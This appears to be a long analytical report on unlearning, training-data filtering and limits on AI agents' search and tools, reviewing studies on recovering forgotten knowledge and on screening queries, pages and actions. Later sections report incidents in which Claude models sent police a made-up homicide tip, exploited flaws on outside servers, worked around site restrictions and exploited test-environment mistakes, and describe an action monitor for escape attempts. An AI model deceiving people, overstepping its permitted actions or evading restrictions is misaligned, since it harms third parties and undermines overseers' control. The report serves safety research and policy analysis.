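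An agent can also stop because of what it reads. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. When the fact appeared only on a page the agent encountered during the task, a DeepSeek model completed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact was, even though it received the page every time. When the user had already stated the harm, the agents still opened the relevant pages but stopped once a page confirmed it.

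## What do unlearning and data filtering achieve once an agent can search?

A model that lacks harmful knowledge can't reveal it, even if it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering the training data or by using unlearning after training. Both methods change only the model's weights, so their value depends on what an agent can find by searching.

### Forgetting one thing and keeping the rest

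An unlearning method starts with two sets of text. The forget set F holds examples of what the model should lose, such as questions about dangerous viruses and their answers. The retain set R holds what it should keep, such as ordinary biology and general conversation. The developer then adjusts the model's weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ; F) + λ · L_retain(θ; R)

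The first term is large while the model can still produce the unwanted answers. The second grows as the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets how much this second term counts. If λ is close to zero, the easiest solution is a model that outputs nonsense, which removes the unwanted answers along with everything else. If λ is very large, the model's weights hardly change and it can still produce the unwanted answers.

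Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the correct next word in the text to be forgotten (the forget set). Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced in 2024, disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text. Researchers still widely use WMDP, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They usually take a score near 25%, the result of guessing among four options, as a sign that the model has forgotten.

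Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling this unlearning. Unlearning originally meant producing a model practically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. A low WMDP score shows only that the model has stopped answering certain questions correctly. They add that a request to forget a fact has no clear boundary. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

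### How unlearning fares in 2026

The distinction matters because a model that has only stopped giving an answer may start giving it again. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed unlearning methods up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found none that achieves forgetting in the strict sense. They think hazardous knowledge requires strict forgetting because a determined attacker may have full access to the weights.

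Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge in several ways. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that recovery rates were well above zero and that questions that required linking several facts often worked better than direct ones. Unlearning seems to have blocked direct recall of a fact while leaving the related facts in place.

Compression can also undo some unlearning. Companies usually store a finished model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculated the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Unlearning that spreads its changes over all the weights can move a typical weight by only about 0.000002 if it is to leave other abilities intact. After compression to 4 bits, the available values are at least 0.0008 apart, roughly 380 times that distance, so rounding erases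 most of the changes.

In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, models that had forgotten a meaningful amount through unlearning regained a few percentage points of accuracy after compression, although earlier research had reported recovery of up to 83%. The unlearning methods whose effects survived compression had lowered accuracy on the target material by only 1.6 points on average. Sadhu and colleagues propose making larger changes to about 3% of the weights, and compression did not reverse the forgetting in a model they treated this way.

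Further training is a more serious problem, since anyone with the weights can do it. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, found that a model treated with a standard unlearning method regained half of the lost capability within 30 training steps.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering avoids much of this, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. They kept the design and training settings the same so they could attribute differences between the models to the filtering.

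The filter first searched for about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside discussions of the subject. It either removed documents containing at least two of these terms or passed them to a small classifier that judged their content. The stricter version removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which included more scientific and instructional text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

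Before measuring the effect, the researchers repaired the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original. On the harder of the two repaired versions, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, though the stricter filter slightly lowered one general knowledge score.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best, failed quickly even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

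Running 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and an attacker with money could run more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, but they expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, even though that material is fairly harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding deliberately false biology to the training data. This didn't clearly help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making them better at guessing.

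Models of this size are far behind the leading ones, but some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Removing individual tokens rather than whole documents preserved more biological knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

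The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When filtering removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a model apparently doesn't need to know a subject well to decline to discuss it.

Most leading developers filter their training data to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these developers' public statements in 2025 and found that no company had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it evaluated the result.

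### The same questions with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues tested what filtering achieves when a model can read the relevant text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The models answered the questions closed-book, then open-book with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models scored near chance closed-book, but almost as well as the unfiltered model open-book, when given an abstract of a few hundred words. In terms of the four-cell design, the effect of stored knowledge was large without documents (K₀) and small with them (K₁).

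The test favoured this result, because the researchers supplied the right abstract and meant the questions to be trivial with it. Even so, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, possibly because background knowledge helps with reading. The gap might be much wider on a task that required a model to apply the biology rather than just find it in the text.

Circuit breaking did much better in the open-book test. This additional training reroutes a model's activations when it processes text on the dangerous subject, disrupting its answers whether the information comes from the weights or from a page. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model resisted answering even when given the abstract. The two defences complement each other because filtering withstands retraining better, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's use of text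 it is given. But no defence held against every combination of attacks they tested.

### Recovering forgotten facts with a search tool

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested unlearned models that had to look things up for themselves. The unlearning targets were harmless facts about 100 famous people. The models' tools included web search, Wikipedia search and a local database of biographies. Chen and colleagues call it tool-mediated recovery when an agent regains unlearned knowledge this way.

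These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-4B and an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation. The score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in the right order, in the model's response, so a score of 57.7 doesn't mean that 57.7% of the answers were right.

| | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
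| Removed by unlearning | 13.1 | 6.0 |

Unlearning lowered the model's score by 13.1 points when it worked alone (K₀) but by only 6.0 when it had tools (K₁), so tools erased more than half of the effect. Tools added 16.9 points to the original model's score and 24.0 to that of the unlearned model, which had more to regain. With tools, the unlearned model scored 10.9 points higher than the original model did without them.

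The overall score combines plain questions, sentences with a blank to fill in, and questions phrased to draw out the unlearned fact. On plain questions alone, unlearning lowered the score by 27.7 points without tools but only 1.5 with them. For a larger model, Qwen-3-8B, unlearning lowered the overall score by 29.9 points without tools and 0.7 with them.

Chen and colleagues also tried three other unlearning methods on the 4-billion-parameter model, and tools reduced the effect of only one. Training the model to say that it doesn't know lowered its score by 14.8 points without tools and 7.1 with them. But gradient ascent lowered it by 11.9 points without tools and 13.5 with them, and a method based on preferred answers lowered it by 6.6 and 7.5. After gradient ascent, tools barely improved the model's answers to plain questions, so the damage may have extended to how it searched or used the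 results. Still, under all four methods, the unlearned model with tools outscored the original model without them.

Unlearning also tended to make the models call tools more often when asked about the people they had been made to forget. That is sensible behaviour for an assistant that doesn't know an answer, and developers usually encourage it.

### Training an agent not to look

Chen and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training, in which the unlearned model practises with simulated tools. For each question about a target, it makes four attempts. Another AI model then scores the whole record of each attempt, including the searches and the pages they returned:

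| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| A refusal or an answer that gives nothing away | +1.0 |
| An ambiguous answer with no clear leak | +0.3 |
| Searching for the target without exposing the answer | −0.5 |
| Information about the target appears during the attempt | −1.0 |
| The final response reveals the answer | −2.0 |

For permitted questions, a correct and helpful answer earns 1.0 and an unnecessary refusal loses 1.0. Without this second set of rewards, the model could score well by refusing every question.

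The training compares each attempt i with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose four attempts earn 1.0 (a refusal), −0.5 (a fruitless search), −1.0 and −2.0, for a mean of −0.625. The refusal is well above the mean and the fruitless search is slightly above it, so the training would mildly encourage both. Partly for this reason, several safe attempts in each group are helpful, and Chen and colleagues tried to include at least two.

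The second stage brought the 4-billion-parameter model's score with tools down from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 44.6 it had scored alone after unlearning. The cost was some neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts related to the target that the model was supposed to keep. That score fell from 60.6 to 55.8. Results for other models and first-stage methods varied:

| Model and first-stage method | Target facts, with tools | Neighbouring knowledge |
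|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, negative preference | 68.6 → 47.5 | 60.6 → 55.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, "I don't know" training | 67.5 → 52.2 | 67.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, preferred answers | 67.1 → 53.9 | 66.4 → 67.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 61.1 → 51.6 | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, negative preference | 61.7 → 41.5 | 77.2 → 71.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, negative preference | 86.0 → 33.8 | 80.7 → 85.7 |

Neighbouring knowledge fell by about 5 or 6 points in three cases and rose in the other three. The largest model had the largest drop in target facts and the largest gain in neighbouring knowledge. This is encouraging, but it is only one model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the training also carried over to search tools that weren't used in training.

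The second stage mostly changes the model's willingness, since the model can still read a biography and find a date in it. It is a form of refusal training that covers searching as well as answering, and someone with the weights might be able to train it away. Its effect was also far from complete, as the 4-billion-parameter model still called a tool for 63.6% of the questions about targets, down from 76.6%.

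### Memory as a third channel

Many agents can also recover unlearned information from notes they keep from earlier conversations. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines agent unlearning as removing chosen information from three channels: the model's weights, the agent's persistent memory, and its use of tools to reacquire the information. Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the fact into a summary or a user profile.

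Their definition sets two limits. If A is the original agent and A⁻ the agent after unlearning, then

Rec(A⁻) ≤ ε_f and Util(A) − Util(A⁻) ≤ ε_r

Rec is the largest average amount of the target knowledge that anyone can recover by any permitted combination of prompts, memory and tools. Util measures performance on everything the agent should keep. An agent therefore fails if anyone can recover the knowledge through even one channel, or if forgetting it makes the agent useless.

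Lin and colleagues tested this with invented authors, so that the models couldn't have been trained on them before the experiment. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on facts about 200 of them, then applied three unlearning methods to make the models forget 5% of the material. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answers, averaged over the six unlearned models.

| | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
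|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| With a search tool | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| With both | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Memory raised the score for forgotten authors in five of the six models. The largest increase was from 16.8 to 30.1, in the model that had seemed to forget most thoroughly. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore unlearned answers. But a diagram in the paper describes a memory store and search files with no record of the forgotten author. If that was true throughout the test, memory can't have supplied the missing facts, and the higher scores may reflect answers that were only closer in wording.

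The search tool lowered both scores because the models used it badly, so this experiment isn't a clean example of a tool recovering what unlearning removed. With the tool, the three models based on Qwen left between 24% and 58% of the questions unanswered. Lin and colleagues also tested the original models only without memory or tools, which leaves two of the four cells empty, so nobody can calculate from their results how much unlearning achieves in a complete agent.

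### Why unlearning can't govern the context

Better unlearning would not solve the problem, according to Shumailov and colleagues. Their argument starts from the best possible case, a model that never saw the forbidden material at all. No unlearning method can do better than that. But a user can still describe the missing concept in the prompt, as in their tiger example. If M is the original model, M⁻ the perfectly unlearned one and X the forbidden questions, then

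M(X) ≈ M⁻(description + X)

Removing the simpler ideas behind the concept would also damage permitted uses, such as help with school essays on chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues therefore call for filters on inputs and outputs as well, but they expect these to be imperfect, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to the ideal case because filtering kept most of the relevant text from them, yet they could still use the abstracts. A prompt may not need to contain the whole answer. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-route method, and tested whether the models could rediscover them. At least one model rediscovered 11 of them without hints. With detailed hints, the unlearned versions of one small model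 did better on average than the original. Some traces of the algorithms may have survived unlearning, so the models may not have reinvented all 11 from scratch.

The argument is strongest for knowledge that fits in a prompt, such as a fact that takes one sentence or a hint about an algorithm that might take a paragraph. It is much less clear that a prompt could replace years of experience in troubleshooting laboratory work. The approximate equality may fail badly there, which makes the case for removing that knowledge from the model stronger.

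### Where removal still helps

A search tool can't easily replace knowledge that a developer has removed from a model if useful documents on the subject are scarce, as they are for practical laboratory skill in virology. But removing such knowledge is also harder, because the model may have learned it indirectly from many loosely related texts, leaving no small set of documents to filter out.

Removing knowledge also helps when a model's weights are open, because the developer can't monitor users or block their requests, and users can train away the model's refusals. Filtering is one of the few protections that stay in place after the weights are released. But users can also connect the model to any search engine, so filtering mainly withholds knowledge that they can't find online. O'Brien and colleagues hope it will be enough against people who lack good training data, but they don't expect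 it to stop someone who has plenty.

A third case is a skill that a model has to learn from a large amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of papers for retraining, and even a context of one million tokens would hold only about 0.3% of that. An agent can search for the relevant passages, but it needs some understanding of the subject to recognize them. Filtering may therefore weaken an agent more on long projects than the open-book test suggests. Researchers could check this by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and a task that takes many steps.

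A filtered model's ability to use documents can even be an advantage when the developer controls the service, because the developer could then give sensitive documents only to trusted users.

### Could a developer remove the manuals?

Knowledge of manuals fits none of these cases well. The documents are plentiful, and a person can find them without a model. Filtering them would also be harder than filtering dangerous biology, where O'Brien and colleagues used 6,000 distinctive terms to find most of what they wanted to remove. The words in a pump manual, such as "password", "reset", "valve" and "port", also appear on many ordinary pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and default settings are narrow facts scattered across a very broad area.

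Repeated information is harder to filter out. If a default password appears on 2,000 pages and a filter catches 95% of them, 100 pages containing it remain in the training data. Rathi and Radford warn that a few missed examples may be enough for a model to learn from. They also found that a more aggressive filter can compensate for poor labelling, but it removes more harmless text.

Researchers also disagree about which computing knowledge is dangerous. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged that 20 of the 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions it examined tested nothing dangerous. One asked which command compresses files, so a model that forgot everything on this test would be worse at routine office work. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them, has a similar problem. Its list of words that indicate hands-on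 attack knowledge includes basic processor instructions such as "call" and "push", which appear in nearly every compiled program.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, measured how well unlearning separates harmful from harmless uses of the same knowledge. They built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, of which cybersecurity was the most common. They trained models on both halves of the pairs, then tried to make them unlearn only the harmful half. With gradient ascent, the similarity of the smallest model's answers to the harmful reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12, but their similarity to the harmless ones also fell, from 0.70 to 0.09. None of the four methods tested, on any of the four models, separated the two uses nearly as well as training on the harmless half alone.

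Ronchetti explains that the damage spreads because attackers and defenders use the same technical words, so a model processes their questions in much the same way until its later layers. The weights involved also serve many unrelated ideas. His remedy changes the weights only in directions that harmless questions don't use. He records the model's activations on harmless security questions and finds the main directions V in which they lie. He then multiplies every weight change ΔW by the projection P = I − VVᵀ. For an activation h that lies entirely in the directions V, Ph = 0, so the change ΔW·P has no effect on it.

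One version of the method kept accuracy on matched harmless questions at 99.6% or higher, but it left much of what it targeted in place. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 41.1% to 39.1% in a Gemma model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in a Granite model. Guessing would give 25%, so Gemma lost about an eighth of its advantage over guessing and Granite lost about half. Some of what remained was presumably harmless, since many of the questions are.

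A developer could probably keep many default passwords out of a model, since a token-level filter can delete a password and leave the rest of the page. But an agent can look up a password more easily than anything else in a manual. The understanding that let Claude recognise the gateway in Monterrey would be harder to replace by searching, and the utility's own engineers would want a model with that understanding to help them protect the utility.

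## What do limits on search and tools achieve, and what do they cost?

Removing information from a model doesn't prevent it from looking that information up later, but a provider that runs the model on its own servers can control what it fetches, what it does afterwards, and for whom. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining such controls with controls on the training data and the weights, because each kind fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

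Suppose a technician asks an agent to find a pump controller's manual and restore the factory settings. The provider could intervene at six points:

| Point of intervention | How it works | Whom it hinders most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent may search | The provider switches the search tool off | Anyone who needs current or product-specific facts |
| What it may ask | A classifier checks each query, or training discourages unsafe ones | People whose ordinary work involves alarming words |
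| Which sites it may open | The software that fetches pages follows a list of allowed or forbidden sites | Owners of equipment from unlisted manufacturers |
| What fetched text it may read | A classifier removes unsafe pages before the model sees them | Security staff, who have to read about attacks |
| What it may do to other systems | Software blocks certain commands or waits for a person's approval | Engineers who want repairs to run unattended |
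| Who the user is | The provider checks identity or qualifications | People without recognised documents |

### Switching search off

An agent without a search tool can't look up a manual, but it retains whatever it stored in training. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured what small open-weight models gain and lose from searching. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and another AI model judged whether each response was harmful.

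On 313 plainly harmful requests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful responses 14.3% of the time without search and 27.3% with it. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gave them 8.8% of the time without search and 7.9% with it, so removing search would not have reduced its harmful responses.

Accuracy was much lower without search. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, the 7-billion-parameter model got 19.7% right without search, 28.1% with search, and 38.3% after training to use search well. The loss would probably be worse for manuals, because a model is unlikely to remember the right page for an obscure product. In the coding experiments by Chen and colleagues, models depended on documentation most when they used little-known libraries.

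Anthropic has accepted this kind of drawback in its own testing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". In one test in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used the form to send police a made-up tip. In other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers.

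Claude gave the police a false tip, though nobody had asked it to deceive them. Reading the page alone would have caused no trouble. But Anthropic couldn't yet rely on its monitoring to catch actions like the false tip, so it suspended live web access in its evaluations, including reading. Customers still have their search tools, and many use Claude on the live web, where Anthropic's evaluators now can't observe how a model behaves.

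### Checking queries and pages

Less drastically, a provider can leave search on and remove the dangerous parts. Zhan and colleagues tried this with two filters. One skipped any search whose query looked unsafe, and the other removed unsafe documents from the results. They compared these filters with SafeSearch, a training method that rewards the agent for searching and answering safely. These are the shares of harmful responses from the 7-billion-parameter model, after training to answer questions with search:

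| Safeguard | 919 mixed harmful requests | 313 plainly harmful requests | 500 disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Skipping unsafe searches | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% |
| Removing unsafe documents | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| SafeSearch without rewards for queries | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

The filters barely helped. An agent can write a harmful answer from its stored knowledge, or after reading pages that are harmless in themselves. Nawal and colleagues likewise found that checking pages on their own missed most harmful cases, while checking the final response caught most of them.

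SafeSearch changes the agent's behaviour through training. The agent practised on a mixture of about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,204 harmful requests. A correct answer to an ordinary question earned a reward. For a harmful request, the final response scored −1.5 if it was harmful and between 1 and 4 if it was safe, depending on how helpful it was. A response that explained the law and suggested a safe alternative could therefore earn more than a bare refusal. The agent also gained 1 point for each safe query and lost 3.5 for each unsafe one. If s is the score of the final response and vₜ the score of query t, the reward was proportional to

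R = s + 0.01 × Σ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ vₜ

leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting. An unsafe first query cost only 0.035, while the gap between a harmful response and a safe one was at least 2.5. Even so, removing the query rewards roughly quadrupled harmful responses to the mixed requests, from 2.2% to 8.9%. Perhaps they worked because they corrected the agent as it wrote the query, before any page could influence it.

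Zhan and colleagues report that harmful responses fell by over 90%, but only in the 7-billion-parameter model. In a 3-billion-parameter model, they fell by 72% on the mixed requests, 76% on the plainly harmful ones, and only 45% on the disguised ones, where almost half of the responses were still harmful. The larger model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same, but its safe responses to disguised requests became less helpful, scoring 2.16 on the four-point scale, down from 2.88.

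SafeSearch training made the agent safer partly by making it search less. The larger model searched in response to 63% to 73% of the harmful requests before training, depending on the collection, and 5% to 22% afterwards. Searching less is reasonable when someone asks for help with a kidnapping, but it would be less helpful to an engineer who asks how to get into a locked controller. The ordinary questions in the experiment were trivia, so the results can't show how the agent would handle the engineer's request. The researchers also didn't test the method on the open web, where harmful material is more common than in Wikipedia.

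Chen and colleagues trained an agent not to seek information about a particular person, and their method works in a similar way. Both methods depend on the request or the query revealing something the agent should avoid, but a query for a pump controller's manual doesn't reveal anything of that kind.

### Choosing the sites

Lists of allowed sites suit organisations that know which sites their agents need. A water utility could allow its agent to open only its suppliers' websites and a few government pages. Its technicians would still get their manuals, and the agent couldn't open a police tip form. Developers who build on Claude can already set such lists.

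The lists are much less useful for a provider with millions of unknown users. Manufacturers publish default passwords on their own sites, which are also the most reliable source for honest technicians. Blocking those sites would send technicians to unofficial copies, which may be outdated or wrong.

The software that fetches the pages also has to enforce a list, because an instruction to the model may not be enough. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude worked around websites' restrictions in tests and internal use. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In the police case, the instructions prohibited logging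 in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

### Why screening reading produces so many false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask agents to look up manuals a million times in a month, and that 10 of these lookups are malicious. A screen catches 90% of the malicious lookups and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless lookups. If π is the malicious share of all lookups, s the share of malicious lookups that the screen catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

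P(malicious | flagged) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)) ≈ 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%

At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 800 hours to check them all. If the provider automatically blocked every flagged lookup, it would turn away about 1,100 legitimate users for each malicious one, and the malicious user could still open the manual in an ordinary browser.

For half of its flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about 9 lookups in a million. A classifier that reads only the request is unlikely to come close to that rate, because a technician and an intruder can type the same words.

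Now suppose that 500 of the million lookups lead an agent to try to change a controller's settings, and that 5 of those attempts are malicious. The same screen would flag 4 or 5 of the malicious attempts and about 5 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags would be right. That share is higher than before because malicious cases are a thousand times more common among the attempts than among the lookups, not because the screen is more accurate. A reviewer could check a month's flags in under an hour.

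Screening actions is therefore the better choice in the example, but it misses the half of malicious users who never have the agent touch a controller. Some of them may give up, but others may have the model write a script and run it themselves, as the attackers in the August 2026 advisory did. The provider's last chance to stop them is while the model is writing the script. Requests to write software that changes a controller's memory, like actions, are much rarer than requests for a manual, so screening them should also produce fewer false alarms.

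A provider could also combine evidence from several lookups by the same user. In the example, the odds that a lookup is malicious start at 1 to 99,999. A flag is 90 times as likely for a malicious lookup as for a harmless one, so one flag raises the odds to about 1 to 1,100. A second independent flag raises them to about 1 to 12, and a third to about 7 to 1. But flags on the same account are rarely independent. Someone who services water pumps may set off the same false alarm every working day. The provider would also have to keep records of what its customers read and search them for suspicious patterns, which many people would dislike for good reason.

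### Screening actions

Screening an action means inspecting a command after the model has written it but before the software carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this, built for the company's own tests. It looks for attempts to escape the testing environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

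Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent evaluations and found that models had made use of mistakes in how staff set up the test environments, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. It published this account at the end of August 2026 and suspended live internet access less than six weeks later. It evidently didn't yet trust its monitoring enough to keep that access.

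The screen has to be separate from the agent because the agent's judgement can fail. When Anthropic assessed earlier cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it found that the model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found that Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

A screen for actions can use evidence that a request for a manual doesn't provide, because a command shows which machine the agent is trying to reach and what it would change. A provider could require proof that the user's employer owns the machine, or the owner could register the controllers that its agents may touch. An honest engineer would usually pass such a check, but an intruder would have trouble doing so.

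Safeguards block legitimate actions less often than legitimate lookups, but the mistake can do more harm. Someone who can't open a manual through an agent loses a few minutes, but if software blocks a legitimate command during a breakdown at night, a pump may stay off until a person steps in. Requiring human approval for every change can cause the same delay, though this is tolerable when changes are infrequent.

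### Checking who the user is

Checking users' identities can distinguish a technician from an intruder who types the same words. Wybitul proposed a framework in which experts divide a subject into categories by risk, and a classifier detects which category an answer belongs to. Basic biology stays open to everyone, while a laboratory protocol for editing genes might require an identity check and information about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user and is done once. It doesn't reveal a user's intentions, but it leaves a record for investigators and deters some people.

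The case for verifying users is strongest where a provider already refuses requests. A vaccine researcher who now gets no answer could get one by proving who they are, and nobody would lose access they have now. If the requirements are strict enough, this needn't reduce safety.

Requiring verification restricts legitimate users' access where a provider now answers freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, while one existing type of safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The rule would also make it harder for someone to obtain dangerous instructions by asking a series of questions that each look innocent.

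The argument works less well for manuals. Models already answer questions about them freely, so requiring verification would place a new burden on electricians, plumbers, farmers and hobbyists as well as engineers at large utilities. Biology has certificates for people who handle dangerous organisms, but many people who repair pumps have no equivalent document. Anyone could also still read the manual on the web without verification. Verification makes more sense for help that people can't easily get elsewhere, such as expert troubleshooting of an attack that isn't working, which security testers need and a novice would struggle to find.

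Verification also links a person's name to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access altogether. Wybitul suggests approving these researchers manually and using privacy-preserving software for the logs. Some harmful knowledge may be impossible to restrict this way, because every part of it is needed for harmless work.

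### A separate library for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine verification with data filtering. A provider could train a model on data with the sensitive material removed, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user. This design would make use of a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given, which is normally a weakness of filtering. They describe the idea in one footnote and didn't build the system.

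Restricting a database of sensitive documents to trusted users would work only for models that people use through the provider, since anyone with the weights could attach their own library. The provider would also have to leave out circuit breaking, at least for trusted users, because that technique disrupts a model's use of sensitive documents. The database would have to contain material that isn't easily available elsewhere. Restricting a library of pump manuals would protect very little, because an untrusted user could find the same manuals with a search engine.

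Documents also can't supply all the skill a model loses through filtering. A provider could instead train one complete model for trusted users and a filtered one for everybody else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the ideal to approximate, because training and running several models is prohibitively expensive.

Roland and colleagues add small modules to a single model and train it so that each module holds one category of dangerous knowledge. The provider can then switch a module on for a user who needs it and has earned enough trust. In 2025, Wybitul had described a similar design as entirely theoretical. Roland and colleagues found that one model trained this way could approximate several models, each trained on data with a different category filtered out.

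The largest model tested in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* had 5 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model has. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not applied the method to its production models. If the method works at full size, it would control access to practical laboratory skill better than a library would, because a module can hold abilities that nobody has written down. It would do little to control access to default passwords, since an agent can look them up whether the module is on or off.

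### Documentation written for agents

Defenders have to read the same material as attackers, and usually more of it, because an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to check every device in a plant against the advisories and find the manual for each one they need to change. CISA recommends changing default passwords, and an agent that refuses to discuss them can't help a small utility follow that advice. A utility with no security specialist probably has the most to gain from an agent that can read its manuals, and may also be the least able to get special access.

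Publishers, meanwhile, want agents to read their pages. Some software companies publish plain-text versions of their documentation for AI agents, because programmers increasingly have agents read it for them. Sellers of other products want agents to read their pages too. Search Engine Journal, the trade site that published Southern's article, also advertised a webinar on making product pages "readable to AI" so that shopping agents wouldn't skip them.

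A provider that stopped its agent from reading technical documentation would annoy both the publishers and its own customers, and some customers would switch to a competitor. Clearer documentation helps every reader, including an attacker's agent, but it also lets manufacturers influence what agents tell people. If the instruction to change the password appears right beside the default password, an agent that looks up the default is more likely to pass on the instruction too.

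### Models that people run themselves

None of these controls apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and connects it to a search engine, because that person decides what it may search for, which sites it may open and what it may do. Safety training remains in the weights, but it may be weak, and users can train it away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation.

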